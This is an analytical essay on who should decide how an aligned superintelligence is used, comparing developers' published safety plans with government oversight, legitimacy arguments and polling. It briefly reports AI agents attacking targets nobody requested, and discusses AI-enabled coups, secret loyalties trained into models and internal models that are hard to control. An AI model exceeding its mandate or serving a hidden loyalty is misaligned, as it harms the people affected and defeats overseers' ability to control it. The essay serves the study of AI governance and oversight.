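# Who should decide how an aligned superintelligence is used: the developer's safety plan or governments

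## The decisions that remain once a superintelligence does what it is told

An aligned superintelligence is an AI system that is far more capable than people and reliably follows the intent of its controllers or of the rules they give it. Nobody has built one, but several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to. If one succeeds, someone still has to decide whom the system obeys, who may use it and who could stop the people in charge of it. The developers of the most capable models mostly say that governments and democratic processes should decide these matters. Critics reply that a developer will have the system before any government acts.

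### What alignment leaves open

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives the usual definition of alignment as ensuring that AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions or values. This definition covers several targets, which Großmann takes from the philosopher Iason Gabriel: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A system that aims at a person's instructions does what the person typed, while one that aims at the person's interests might refuse for that person's own good. Großmann calls the choice of target a normative problem, separate from finding out what people want. Some philosophers would use a fair process to choose the principles. Großmann thinks this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but adds that somebody must then define the fair process.

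Even when a system's target is settled, the question remains of whose target it is. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that nobody can judge whether a system is aligned without knowing for whom, to what degree and by what standard. A model that does exactly what a chief executive wants is aligned with the chief executive but may be badly misaligned with the staff, the shareholders or the country.

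The essay *Alignment is not enough* distinguishes two senses of "alignment". In the "value-free" sense, people can get an AI to do what they want without it also trying things that almost nobody would want, such as gathering power so that its makers cannot switch it off. "Strong" alignment means that the AI does what humanity collectively values, or would value if it were more enlightened. A strongly aligned system would in principle refuse an order that most of humanity would reject, but a system aligned only in the value-free sense would carry it out, so it matters most who gives the orders when alignment is only value-free. Großmann doubts that anyone can guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions, but people who disagree about who should control a superintelligence assume for the sake of argument that it can be aligned.

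How much it matters who decides depends on how far ahead the system is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would go well beyond AGI, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. It might follow quickly through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then do the same. Some writers think the first state or company to build it could take over the world. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. A few early choices could bind everyone else if the lead is large and lasting, but if the sceptics are right, a developer's early decisions can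 be corrected because rivals and governments have time to catch up.

A safety plan is a developer's published account of how it will keep its most capable systems from causing catastrophe. It includes a safety framework, which lays out danger thresholds and procedures, and any strategy papers the developer has issued. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, obliges large developers to publish a framework and defines the catastrophes it must address. The model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. It must also do one of three things:

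- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commit a cyberattack, or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute's definition does not cover a chief executive who directs an obedient model towards political power and supervises each step. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. A developer can therefore comply fully with the text of the statute without writing down who may command its best model.

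### Five questions about power

The decisions that alignment leaves open are the post-alignment power questions. There are five.

1. Who may instruct the system? It could be a chief executive, a board, a government or any paying customer within limits. *Alignment is not enough* sketches a council of states, including the United States and China, whose members would each hold part of a secret key, so that the system would work only on tasks they all approved. Its author expects cancer research to pass easily and military uses to have a harder time.

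2. Who has access to it? People can use a system within limits that someone else has set, so access is a separate matter from command. OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly while at first reserving its strongest cybersecurity abilities for trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Governments make such choices too. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), investors and executives asked for rules in place of ad hoc decisions about who gets the most capable models.

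3. Who sets the rules it follows, and who can change them? Some rules enter through training. Others sit in the system prompt, a standing text that the model receives ahead of every request, and a single edit there can matter a good deal. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, recount that the system prompt of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at one point told it to ignore sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation.

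4. Who receives the gains? Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, expects automation by default to move income from workers to owners of capital. If AI companies came to supply most of a government's revenue, Hadshar adds, the government would lose a selfish reason to look after its citizens. The essay *All Watched Over* (2026) recalls a tentative suggestion by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI systems aligned to human values might one day hand out resources to people. Whoever chose those values would then have a large say in the distribution.

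5. Who can check the controllers, or remove them? Strikes and uprisings work because rulers need workers and soldiers, and Hadshar points out that they lose their bite once machines do both jobs. This is the background to the fear of an AI-enabled coup, a seizure of power by a person or small group that relies on AI in place of human supporters.

Each question is partly practical and partly about legitimacy, meaning the standing to make decisions that bind others. A developer could be fully able to impose such decisions while having very little standing to make them.

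### Deciding, carrying out and checking

Much of the argument about who should decide treats three jobs as one: deciding a question, carrying out the decision, and checking the people who carry it out. Suppose a legislature decides that only licensed laboratories may use a model for work on viruses. The developer's engineers still create the accounts, write the filters and keep the logs. Where the law is vague, they fill in the detail. Even if the legislature has decided nothing, the engineers still do this work, because at any time a laboratory either has an account or does not. A developer can therefore sincerely say that it is not the one deciding, even while its engineers do all the work of implementation.

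A recent case involved all three jobs. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They therefore shared the decision with the government to some degree, though consultation doesn't establish who would have had the final say in a disagreement. The companies carried out the decision, since they had the models and the findings. An official checking that the report was complete would have needed access to the models or to the people who ran them.

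Checks fail most easily when the people being checked can disregard the results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers, urges OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override its Safety Advisory Group. Stix and colleagues want a dedicated oversight board and a dedicated deployment team to supervise how a company uses its own unreleased models. Another option is an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor to whom the developer gives access similar to an employee's.

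### The first week

Suppose a developer finishes training a model on a Monday. Tests show, as well as tests can, that the model is aligned in the value-free sense and much more capable than any public model. The developer's safety plan covers weapons, cyberattacks and escape, but nobody has planned what to do with a system that works. At least four decisions must be made by the end of the week.

Someone has to decide who in the company can use the superintelligence. Stix and colleagues describe access for the whole company, for chosen teams, or for a handful of leaders, at the extreme the chief executive alone. Other AI systems may also be users. Wide access gives contractors and staff of every kind a very powerful tool, while narrow access leaves hardly anyone in a position to notice abuse. Someone also has to decide which version people can use. Developers keep "helpful-only" variants for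 research, which lack the safety filters of public models, and Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that insiders with these variants have much more scope for misuse. Without a plan, the managers who run the computing systems make these decisions, and they answer to the chief executive.

If the chief executive gives the model an order that its written rules forbid, alignment does not settle what it should do, because a system that follows its controllers' intentions still needs a ranking of those controllers when they conflict. If training has placed the rules above any one person's orders, the model refuses until someone retrains it or switches to a helpful-only variant. In practice, the decision belongs to whoever can edit the system prompt or the model itself, who may not be the chief executive. Stix and colleagues note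 that an employee free to write the system prompt could tell the model always to act in that employee's own interest. Someone who secretly trained the model to do the same would have given it a secret loyalty, a concealed disposition to serve a particular person or group.

Current rules don't guarantee that a national government will promptly hear about a model used only inside the company that built it. California's SB 53 requires a public report when a developer deploys a new model, but it defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, so a model kept inside the company triggers no such report. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a model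 working as intended is not an incident. New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text, according to Delaney and colleagues. They find the European rules less clear about internal use, although companies that sign the EU's code of practice must describe to the European AI Office how they use a model, including to develop other models. The chief executive and the company's lawyers therefore decide whether to tell a national government, and they may well choose to, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with cryptographic weaknesses.

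The last decision is whether the model starts work on its successor. Research managers will want it to, since rivals may be close behind. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic commits, "as an experiment", to keeping each model that advances the frontier off research into improving future models for the first 14 days after training. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, citing Reuters, compares the 14 days with the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly small. Häggström supposes that six more generations of models might be enough once self-improvement takes off, and six such waits add up to 84 days. This is probably the hardest of the four decisions to undo. A company can close an account or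 inform a ministry late, but a successor that the model helped to train may carry forward whatever its controllers wanted in the first week.

### Models that stay inside the company

Parts of this example already have real counterparts. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 24 November 2026 based on more than two dozen unnamed sources, says both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources described a debate over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

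The companies' own documents show that developers have used models internally for weeks or months before the public heard of them or could use them. According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it in 2023, and Anthropic used Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic was describing a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily and that it had no plans to release, though it was a smaller improvement over its predecessor than Mythos had been. Delaney and colleagues expect the gap between internal use and release to widen if developers grow reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since a release would also help their competitors.

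The internal models that Mills' sources described only partly match the first-week example. The sources said that the models had yet to surpass people in virtually every field and were hard to control, which is the opposite of aligned. But someone must also make decisions about the accounts, the orders and the work on successors when a model is disobedient, and developers currently make most of those decisions.

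Two questions follow. The first is whether a developer may properly leave the post-alignment power questions to governments, or must answer for them itself because it will hold the system. The second is what a developer can credibly promise about decisions that it says are not its own. It can make a restraint pledge, a promise not to do something, such as not to use AI to gain political power; Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small example. It can make an enabling pledge, a promise to keep governments and the public able to decide, for example by disclosing capabilities or admitting inspectors. Or it can make a handover pledge, a promise to pass control or benefits to a named body when a stated condition is met. Any of these is a credible commitment only if others have reason to believe the developer will keep it, because breaking it would harm the developer or be impossible when the time comes.

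## What developers' documents hand to governments and what they keep

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all published views on who should govern very capable AI. OpenAI defers to democratic governments. Google DeepMind's safety researchers say governance is at least as important as their own work but treat it as outside the scope of a technical plan. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, does not fully trust either governments or companies with the technology and wants checks on both. None of the three companies proposes much change to who inside a company may give a superintelligence orders.

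These publications are good evidence of what the companies profess, but not of how they behave. OpenAI wrote for legislators, Google DeepMind's researchers wrote mainly for other researchers, and Amodei's essays appear on a personal website. Someone who read only the papers wouldn't know if a company called for a law in a policy paper and then lobbied against the bill, or left a danger out of its research agenda while one of its teams worked on that danger. But the papers show which decisions each company is publicly willing to offer governments and which it proposes to keep.

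### Who writes the rules and who releases the model

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. This authority would inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and restrict how widely developers could deploy them. It would focus on existential risk and leave questions such as what an AI may say to individual countries. The three also wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the "bounds and defaults" of AI systems, with users free to choose within those bounds. They admitted they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this, and until one exists, the company and current law set the bounds.

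Three years later, in June 2026, OpenAI proposed a detailed framework for the United States in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Its central principle is that democratic governments "must ultimately determine the rules, safeguards, and accountability mechanisms". OpenAI also argues that no single company should decide how fast AI advances. Its reasons are partly about legitimacy, because representative governments answer to the public and can correct their course. They are also practical, because the federal government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that no company can match.

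OpenAI's plan centres on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests some models before release in partnership with developers. OpenAI wants Congress to give CAISI permanent legal authority, money and staff. Once CAISI had the expertise, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before releasing them. CAISI would test each model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

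Congress would therefore set the general rules and CAISI would do much of the checking, while the developer would carry out the rules and decide whether to release each model. This is consistent with OpenAI's principle, because a legislature that chose this arrangement would have determined the rules. But a company that thought CAISI too cautious could release its model anyway and explain its decision publicly. It would risk damage to its reputation, and liability if severe harm followed.

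The blueprint does not argue directly against giving CAISI a veto, but OpenAI does raise concerns about capacity and speed. It says that new duties should reach the agency gradually, that slow evaluations could discourage developers from releasing models in small steps, and that several sources of expertise are better than "a single institutional gatekeeper". These are decent reasons to withhold a veto from an agency that cannot yet do the tests, but weaker reasons to withhold it from the well-funded CAISI that OpenAI hopes to see. OpenAI wants the agency to be able to take on new responsibilities as risks become clearer, but it names no level of capability at which those should include a veto.

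Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were describing what superintelligence would eventually require, whereas the blueprint is for a law that Congress could pass now. That difference may explain why their inspector could restrict deployment and the blueprint's adviser could not, though the change may also be a retreat.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June 2026, Amodei would give the government more power over releases. He compares the most capable models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and bases his proposed regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test models above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a release if the tests revealed unacceptable risks of these kinds. In an accompanying framework of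 the same title, Anthropic adds that transparency alone is no longer sufficient, and opposes any federal override of state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as its own proposal. OpenAI also wants its framework in place before Congress overrides state laws on the same risks, but that framework would not let the government block a release.

Amodei wants to keep the government's veto narrow because regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, a problem Anthropic had also met with its voluntary rules. Amodei writes that under a fixed list of requirements, the least important ones can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks turn out to be missing from it. Amodei also wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which would be harder to provide if officials could block a model for any reason.

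Both proposals concentrate on public release, which comes too late for the model in the first-week example because the company is already using it internally. OpenAI's blueprint partly fills this gap. Outside assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine "highly capable internal deployments" and progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and report their findings to CAISI. An assessor might well discover that only five people had access to a very powerful model, but neither the assessor nor CAISI would have the authority to make them stop using it.

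By November 2026, Amodei was asking for a legal limit that would also apply inside companies. His outline for legislation has five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI. The speed limits would restrict how a developer uses its own unreleased model, at least for work on a successor.

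Deferring to government also requires a government willing to take charge. At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei, by contrast, welcomes the accord for advocating steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. Several companies had asked the government to take charge, but for the time being it had largely left the work to them.

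### Which dangers make the list

OpenAI's blueprint lists the severe risks that a federal law should address: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; progress towards recursive self-improvement; misalignment; and loss of control. The list does not include seizure of power by a developer or a government.

Some of the blueprint's measures would still help against a threat from a developer's own leaders. They would protect employees who report violations of law from retaliation, and require developers to guard their unreleased models against insiders as well as outside thieves. But a company's security staff normally answer to its leaders, so they are a weak defence when the leaders are the threat. OpenAI also asks whether humans can still "understand, guide, and shape" the course of advanced AI once it is improving itself. OpenAI addresses which humans should do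 the guiding only in principle, by pointing to representative government.

Google DeepMind's researchers are more explicit about what they leave out. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort the dangers of AGI into four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user tells the AI to do something harmful, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent.
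- **Mistakes:** the AI causes harm without knowing that it will.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, without anyone intending it.

The paper is about the first two kinds of risk. Shah and colleagues set structural risks aside because these risks often need new norms or institutions, and because deciding what counts as a solution "may require a broader political discussion involving multiple stakeholders". Their examples include growing inequality, a gradual loss of human control over politics and the economy, and surveillance that makes a dictatorship much harder to dislodge. They add that better alignment techniques would at least make solutions easier to put into practice. If engineers can train a model to follow any given specification, regulators can write the specification it is trained to follow.

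Shah and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their plan. They describe technical work as half of the picture and leave it to society to judge which harms count as severe. They plan for a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. Any research agenda needs limits, and specialists in monitoring and oversight have no special standing to redesign political institutions.

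Even so, the four areas do not cover the earlier example of a chief executive who orders an obedient model to help gain political power. If the chief executive speaks for the developer, the order is neither misuse nor misalignment, because both are defined by the developer's intent. It isn't a mistake, because the model knows what it is doing. Nor is it a structural risk, because somebody intends the harm and could have prevented it by behaving differently. The order could count as misuse if the chief executive was acting without the company's knowledge, but that depends on who "the developer" is, which Shah and colleagues do not specify. They do acknowledge that their four areas are not exhaustive.

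In their fuller definition, Shah and colleagues describe structural risks as building up slowly enough that people in principle have plenty of time to counteract them. But elsewhere in the paper they think it plausible that automated research could set off a runaway loop, which would leave "very little calendar time" to notice problems and react. If that happened, the broader political discussion might have to end before most participants knew it was needed.

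Google DeepMind has since revised its Frontier Safety Framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, the main changes in September 2025 were to add harmful manipulation as a risk, treat misalignment more broadly, promise more openness about what the company discloses to outsiders, and extend safeguards to large-scale internal use. None of these changes determines who may command a model, although the last covers models that the public has not seen.

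### Distrust of governments and companies alike

Amodei gives the seizure of power far more attention in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). The essay imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of an AI system that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. One of the essay's five dangers is that this country might do what its owner wants. Like Hadshar, Amodei fears rulers who no longer need people to carry out their orders. AI could run swarms of armed drones, search a whole population's communications for signs of disloyalty, shape each person's opinions over years, and advise its owner on strategy.

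The essay ranks the actors who might use AI in this way, from the most worrying to the least:

1. The Chinese Communist Party, because China combines strong AI with an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state.
2. Democracies with advanced AI. They have safeguards against turning the army or the intelligence services on their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get round them.
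3. Undemocratic countries that host large data centres, which their governments could seize.
4. AI companies, a group that includes Anthropic.

Amodei calls the last entry, AI companies, "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to write. These companies have data centres, models, expertise and, in some cases, daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, whom they could try to brainwash. But they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so much of what they would have to build would be illegal, or at least very suspicious.

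Amodei's own premises give reason to question the order of the list. He warns that the leader in AI may pull away from everyone else, because each generation of AI can help build the next, and concludes that an authoritarian country must not start this process first. But in the United States, companies are building the leading models, not the government. A company with a runaway lead would still lack legitimacy, but it might be able to acquire the infrastructure. Still, a state already has police, prisons and an army, so it is reasonable to worry more about what it would do with the same model.

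By June, Amodei had concluded in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI will soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He cites the East India Company and the American Gilded Age as cases in which companies captured the state or took on some of its functions.

Amodei proposes specific limits on governments. Autonomous weapons should respond to court orders and legislation as well as to senior officers, perhaps through an off switch held by judges or a legal review panel. The law should ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and stop the government from buying Americans' personal data for bulk surveillance. Any person or organisation facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in the case.

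The proposals for companies are less detailed. Amodei says that regulation is one way to restrain them, and refers readers to the plan for testing and blocking models. But the government could block models only for the four listed risks, which do not include a company's pursuit of political power. Amodei also wants AI companies to separate powers more than private firms usually do, and gives the example of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. The January essay also suggests that companies could publicly rule out certain actions.

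Although Amodei argues for checks on both sides, the legal limits on seizing power apply mostly to the state. This has some merit, because if officials could block any model whose owner seemed too influential, a president could use that power against a company merely for being annoying. But if the law doesn't restrain a company's leaders from seizing power, something else must, and an internal trust may not be enough.

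Amodei is more willing to rely on the state to decide who receives the gains. If AI permanently reduces the demand for human labour, governments may have to provide long-term income support, such as a universal basic income. They could fund it by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax. Governments would then decide how some of the wealth is shared, but the company would still control the system that produced it.

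In OpenAI's blueprint, the government evaluates models, buys them and uses them to defend the country. OpenAI would bar federal agencies from using models that had not undergone a safety evaluation, and it argues that more computing capacity would let the United States "evaluate, govern, and deploy" advanced AI when national security demands it. Its list of severe risks does not include the government abusing a properly evaluated model. A reader who shares Amodei's worries about democracies would find this a serious omission, because the blueprint would strengthen a kind of actor that he ranks second among the dangers.

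By September, Amodei's own emphasis had shifted towards keeping AI under control at all. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) opens by listing loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, but not the seizure of power. Two things had persuaded Amodei that AI progress must slow down. AI was greatly speeding up the development of new AI, and in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked it to attack. The essay proposes embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments.

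The plan bears indirectly on who decides. Amodei writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", and that slower progress would allow more time for public deliberation. This supports holding the debate but leaves open whose orders a superintelligence should follow if one arrives before the debate is over. The five principles for legislation in the November essay do not cover this question either. The embedded evaluators may be the most relevant part, because one of their tasks is to check that a company keeps its commitments. If a developer pledged restraint over political power, the evaluators would be well placed to notice a breach.

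Meta has argued for spreading the technology widely instead. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended open-source AI in 2024 partly by arguing that it prevents power from concentrating. If anyone can download a model, no single company controls access to it. But in July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Meta would then be deciding who has access to its most powerful systems, much as its competitors do.

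### How outside graders read the plans

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses these plans. For the July edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The industry's weakest category was "existential safety", in which Anthropic and OpenAI each received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. Those three did better on governance and accountability, where Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-.

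In its notes for the previous edition, from winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no explicit strategy at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind explaining how the company would ensure control or alignment of AGI. It found that all three had regularly updated their research and planning, but none had published a plan that quantified the risk of failure. On this reading, the companies have yet to show how they would make such a system follow instructions, let alone who would give those instructions.

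The grades have some of the same limits as the documents, because the reviewers worked largely from public policies, research, press reports and company disclosures. The institute also sent a survey, which five of the nine companies completed. A company with a good private plan could therefore receive a poor grade, and one that writes well about safety could receive a better grade than its conduct deserves.

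The indicator for company strategy in the winter notes is also about control and alignment, not about who holds the resulting power. A developer could satisfy it with a convincing plan for a superintelligence that obeyed the company's chief executive in everything.

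## The argument that these decisions belong to governments

A developer may have four good reasons to leave questions about power after alignment out of its safety plan. It has no right to settle them for everyone, it would profit from some of the answers, and it cannot make its rivals comply. Its safety staff may also do their job worse if they take sides in political fights. The first three reasons favour letting governments decide, though not always the same kind of government, while the fourth is mainly a reason for the developer to keep quiet.

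### Authorisation and accountability

The argument from legitimacy has three premises:

1. Whoever decides whom a superintelligence obeys makes a decision that binds everyone, including people who never bought or used the system.
2. Nobody may make such decisions without authorisation from the people they bind, and without having to answer to those people afterwards.
3. A company has no such authorisation and answers mainly to its owners and customers, whereas a democratic government wins authorisation at elections and answers to voters and courts.

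Governments should therefore decide, however wise the company's leaders are.

The second premise is old. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, reconstruct it from early modern Reformed political thought, which based authority on a covenant and allowed people to resist unlawful rule. They conclude that the governed must authorise public power, including the power that algorithms now exercise over welfare or housing. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds the standard of non-domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's life at will, even if it never does. Even a well-meaning developer fails this standard, because the people its decisions affect have no practical way to contest them.

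Companies have some legitimacy of their own. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) traces it to market competition, contracts and accountability to shareholders, and traces a state's legitimacy to constitutional order and the rule of law. But competition only gives a company legitimacy with people who can take their business elsewhere. It would give the company little legitimacy with people who were affected by a superintelligence but weren't customers, or with customers once the system had no serious rival.

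In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) argues that publishing rules does not make their author accountable to the people who live under them. The paper discusses the 79-page "constitution" that Anthropic published in January 2026, which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. Under the constitution, Anthropic's instructions rank above those of business customers and users, but Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A defender of the developers might reply that someone has to decide, and that a thoughtful company is better than a careless one. Abiri admires the document but thinks this reply confuses transparency with legitimacy. Abiri adds that a very thorough corporate document can make political questions look settled when they should stay open. That is probably the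 best reason for a developer to say little about power, or at least to label what it says as provisional.

Who writes the rules seems to affect what they contain. In 2023, as Abiri recounts, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about a thousand Americans to contribute principles for an AI constitution, and roughly half of the result overlapped with Anthropic's own version. A model trained on the public's principles was less biased on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on language and reasoning. Abiri complains that Anthropic's 2026 constitution never mentions the experiment. But a sample of a thousand Americans has no authority to bind anyone either, so the experiment is better evidence that consultation is feasible than that it confers a right to rule. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that countries with their own national AI models repeatedly draft,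 test and revise a constitution with public input. It argues that the national setting provides a democratic legitimacy that commercial AI cannot have, though someone must still decide whom to invite.

A company could also set up a body that resembles a public institution. Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions. Abiri thinks that such a body can make decisions less arbitrary, but that it cannot justify the company having so much power over public speech. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal similarly think that technology companies may strengthen accountability and transparency in global AI governance, but currently lack the right kind of authority to make it democratic.

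The third premise assumes too much about governments. Abiri describes how public agencies that automate their decisions can deprive people of comprehensible reasons, a say in the rules and a proper appeal, and so weaken citizens' grounds for accepting their authority. A president who privately chose the people allowed to command a superintelligence would create the same problem on a larger scale. A government's participation also does not guarantee public authorisation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that officials and executives negotiated the White House's voluntary commitments on AI without public deliberation or legislation. The argument from legitimacy therefore supports a public procedure that people can challenge, and supports governments only to the extent that they provide one.

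The argument may also extend further than developers would like, to the decision to build a superintelligence at all. Lazar and Pascal, in *AGI and Democracy*, ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI. If a company needs public authorisation to decide how everyone will live with a superintelligence, it is hard to see why it would not also need authorisation to build one. A developer that defers to governments on use but decides for itself whether to build applies the principle selectively.

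### Which government, and what of people outside it?

The United States government answers to American voters, but the first premise concerns everyone. A farmer in Kenya has no more say over Congress than over OpenAI. By the argument's own standard, a single national government would lack authority over most of the people its decision affected.

*AGI and World Government* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, considers an extreme case of this problem. If an intelligence explosion is large enough, the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government, because no one else could resist it. Forethought says this possibility makes some arrangements more attractive, though it holds these views weakly and does not claim that the arrangements are best all things considered. It would prefer a coalition of democratic countries to a single country or a coalition of all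 countries. The coalition's founding agreement would expire after a set number of years, so that members could design something better with help from the new systems.

Forethought would also give each member a fixed, weighted share of the votes. Fixed shares would prevent a country from winning control by rapidly adding citizens, perhaps digital ones. The shares would be weighted because, with one vote per country, about 100 small states would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought concedes that fixed shares could eventually become badly disproportionate.

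Forethought gives several reasons for leaving the rest of the world out of the project. The United States would probably refuse to give up so much power, and pushing for a global democracy might lead it to act alone. Forethought also counts the move from one ruler to a hundred million represented people as a gain of eight orders of magnitude, and the move from hundreds of millions to 8 billion as a gain of only one. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents thought well of government by a strong leader or the army, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

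These are reasons to expect better results from a coalition, particularly a lower risk of autocracy, but they do not show that it would have authority over the billions of people outside it. Forethought's proposal would offer those people large benefits and credible assurances about their countries' sovereignty, but no formal vote. Someone who accepts the argument from legitimacy must either accept the coalition as a temporary second-best arrangement or insist on global consent, which is unlikely to come. Accepting the coalition seems more defensible, as long as its members really would renegotiate when the agreement expired.

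### Whom the public wants to decide

Abiri's *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean that the people subject to a power widely believe its holders exercise it rightfully. Polls are direct, if crude, evidence of such belief, but much weaker evidence that anyone has the standing to decide, which this argument depends on.

Pollsters have several times come close to asking Americans who should decide. The Future of Life Institute published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which explicitly covers superhuman AI. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) reports a Fox News survey on AI oversight. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, commissioned the poll reported in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) during Anthropic's dispute with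 the Pentagon. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares confidence in government and in companies.

| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 29 September–5 October 2025; 2,000 US adults | "Who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI" | Top three: international scientific organisations, national regulators, independent scientific organisations. Technology companies came fourth. |
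| Balara | 12–15 December 2025; 1,001 registered voters | Who should oversee AI | Technology industry 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24%, president 11%, no regulation about 10% |
| ITIF | 25 February 2026; 1,976 US adults | Whom respondents trust on AI decisions | Independent scientific or ethics board 22%, military 14%, AI companies 14%, not sure 25% |
| ITIF | Same | Whether AI companies may restrict uses such as domestic surveillance, or must give the military full access | May restrict 53%, full access 29% |
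| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026; 5,119 US adults | Confidence in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively" and in companies "to develop and use AI responsibly" | Democrats are now more sceptical of the government than Republicans are |

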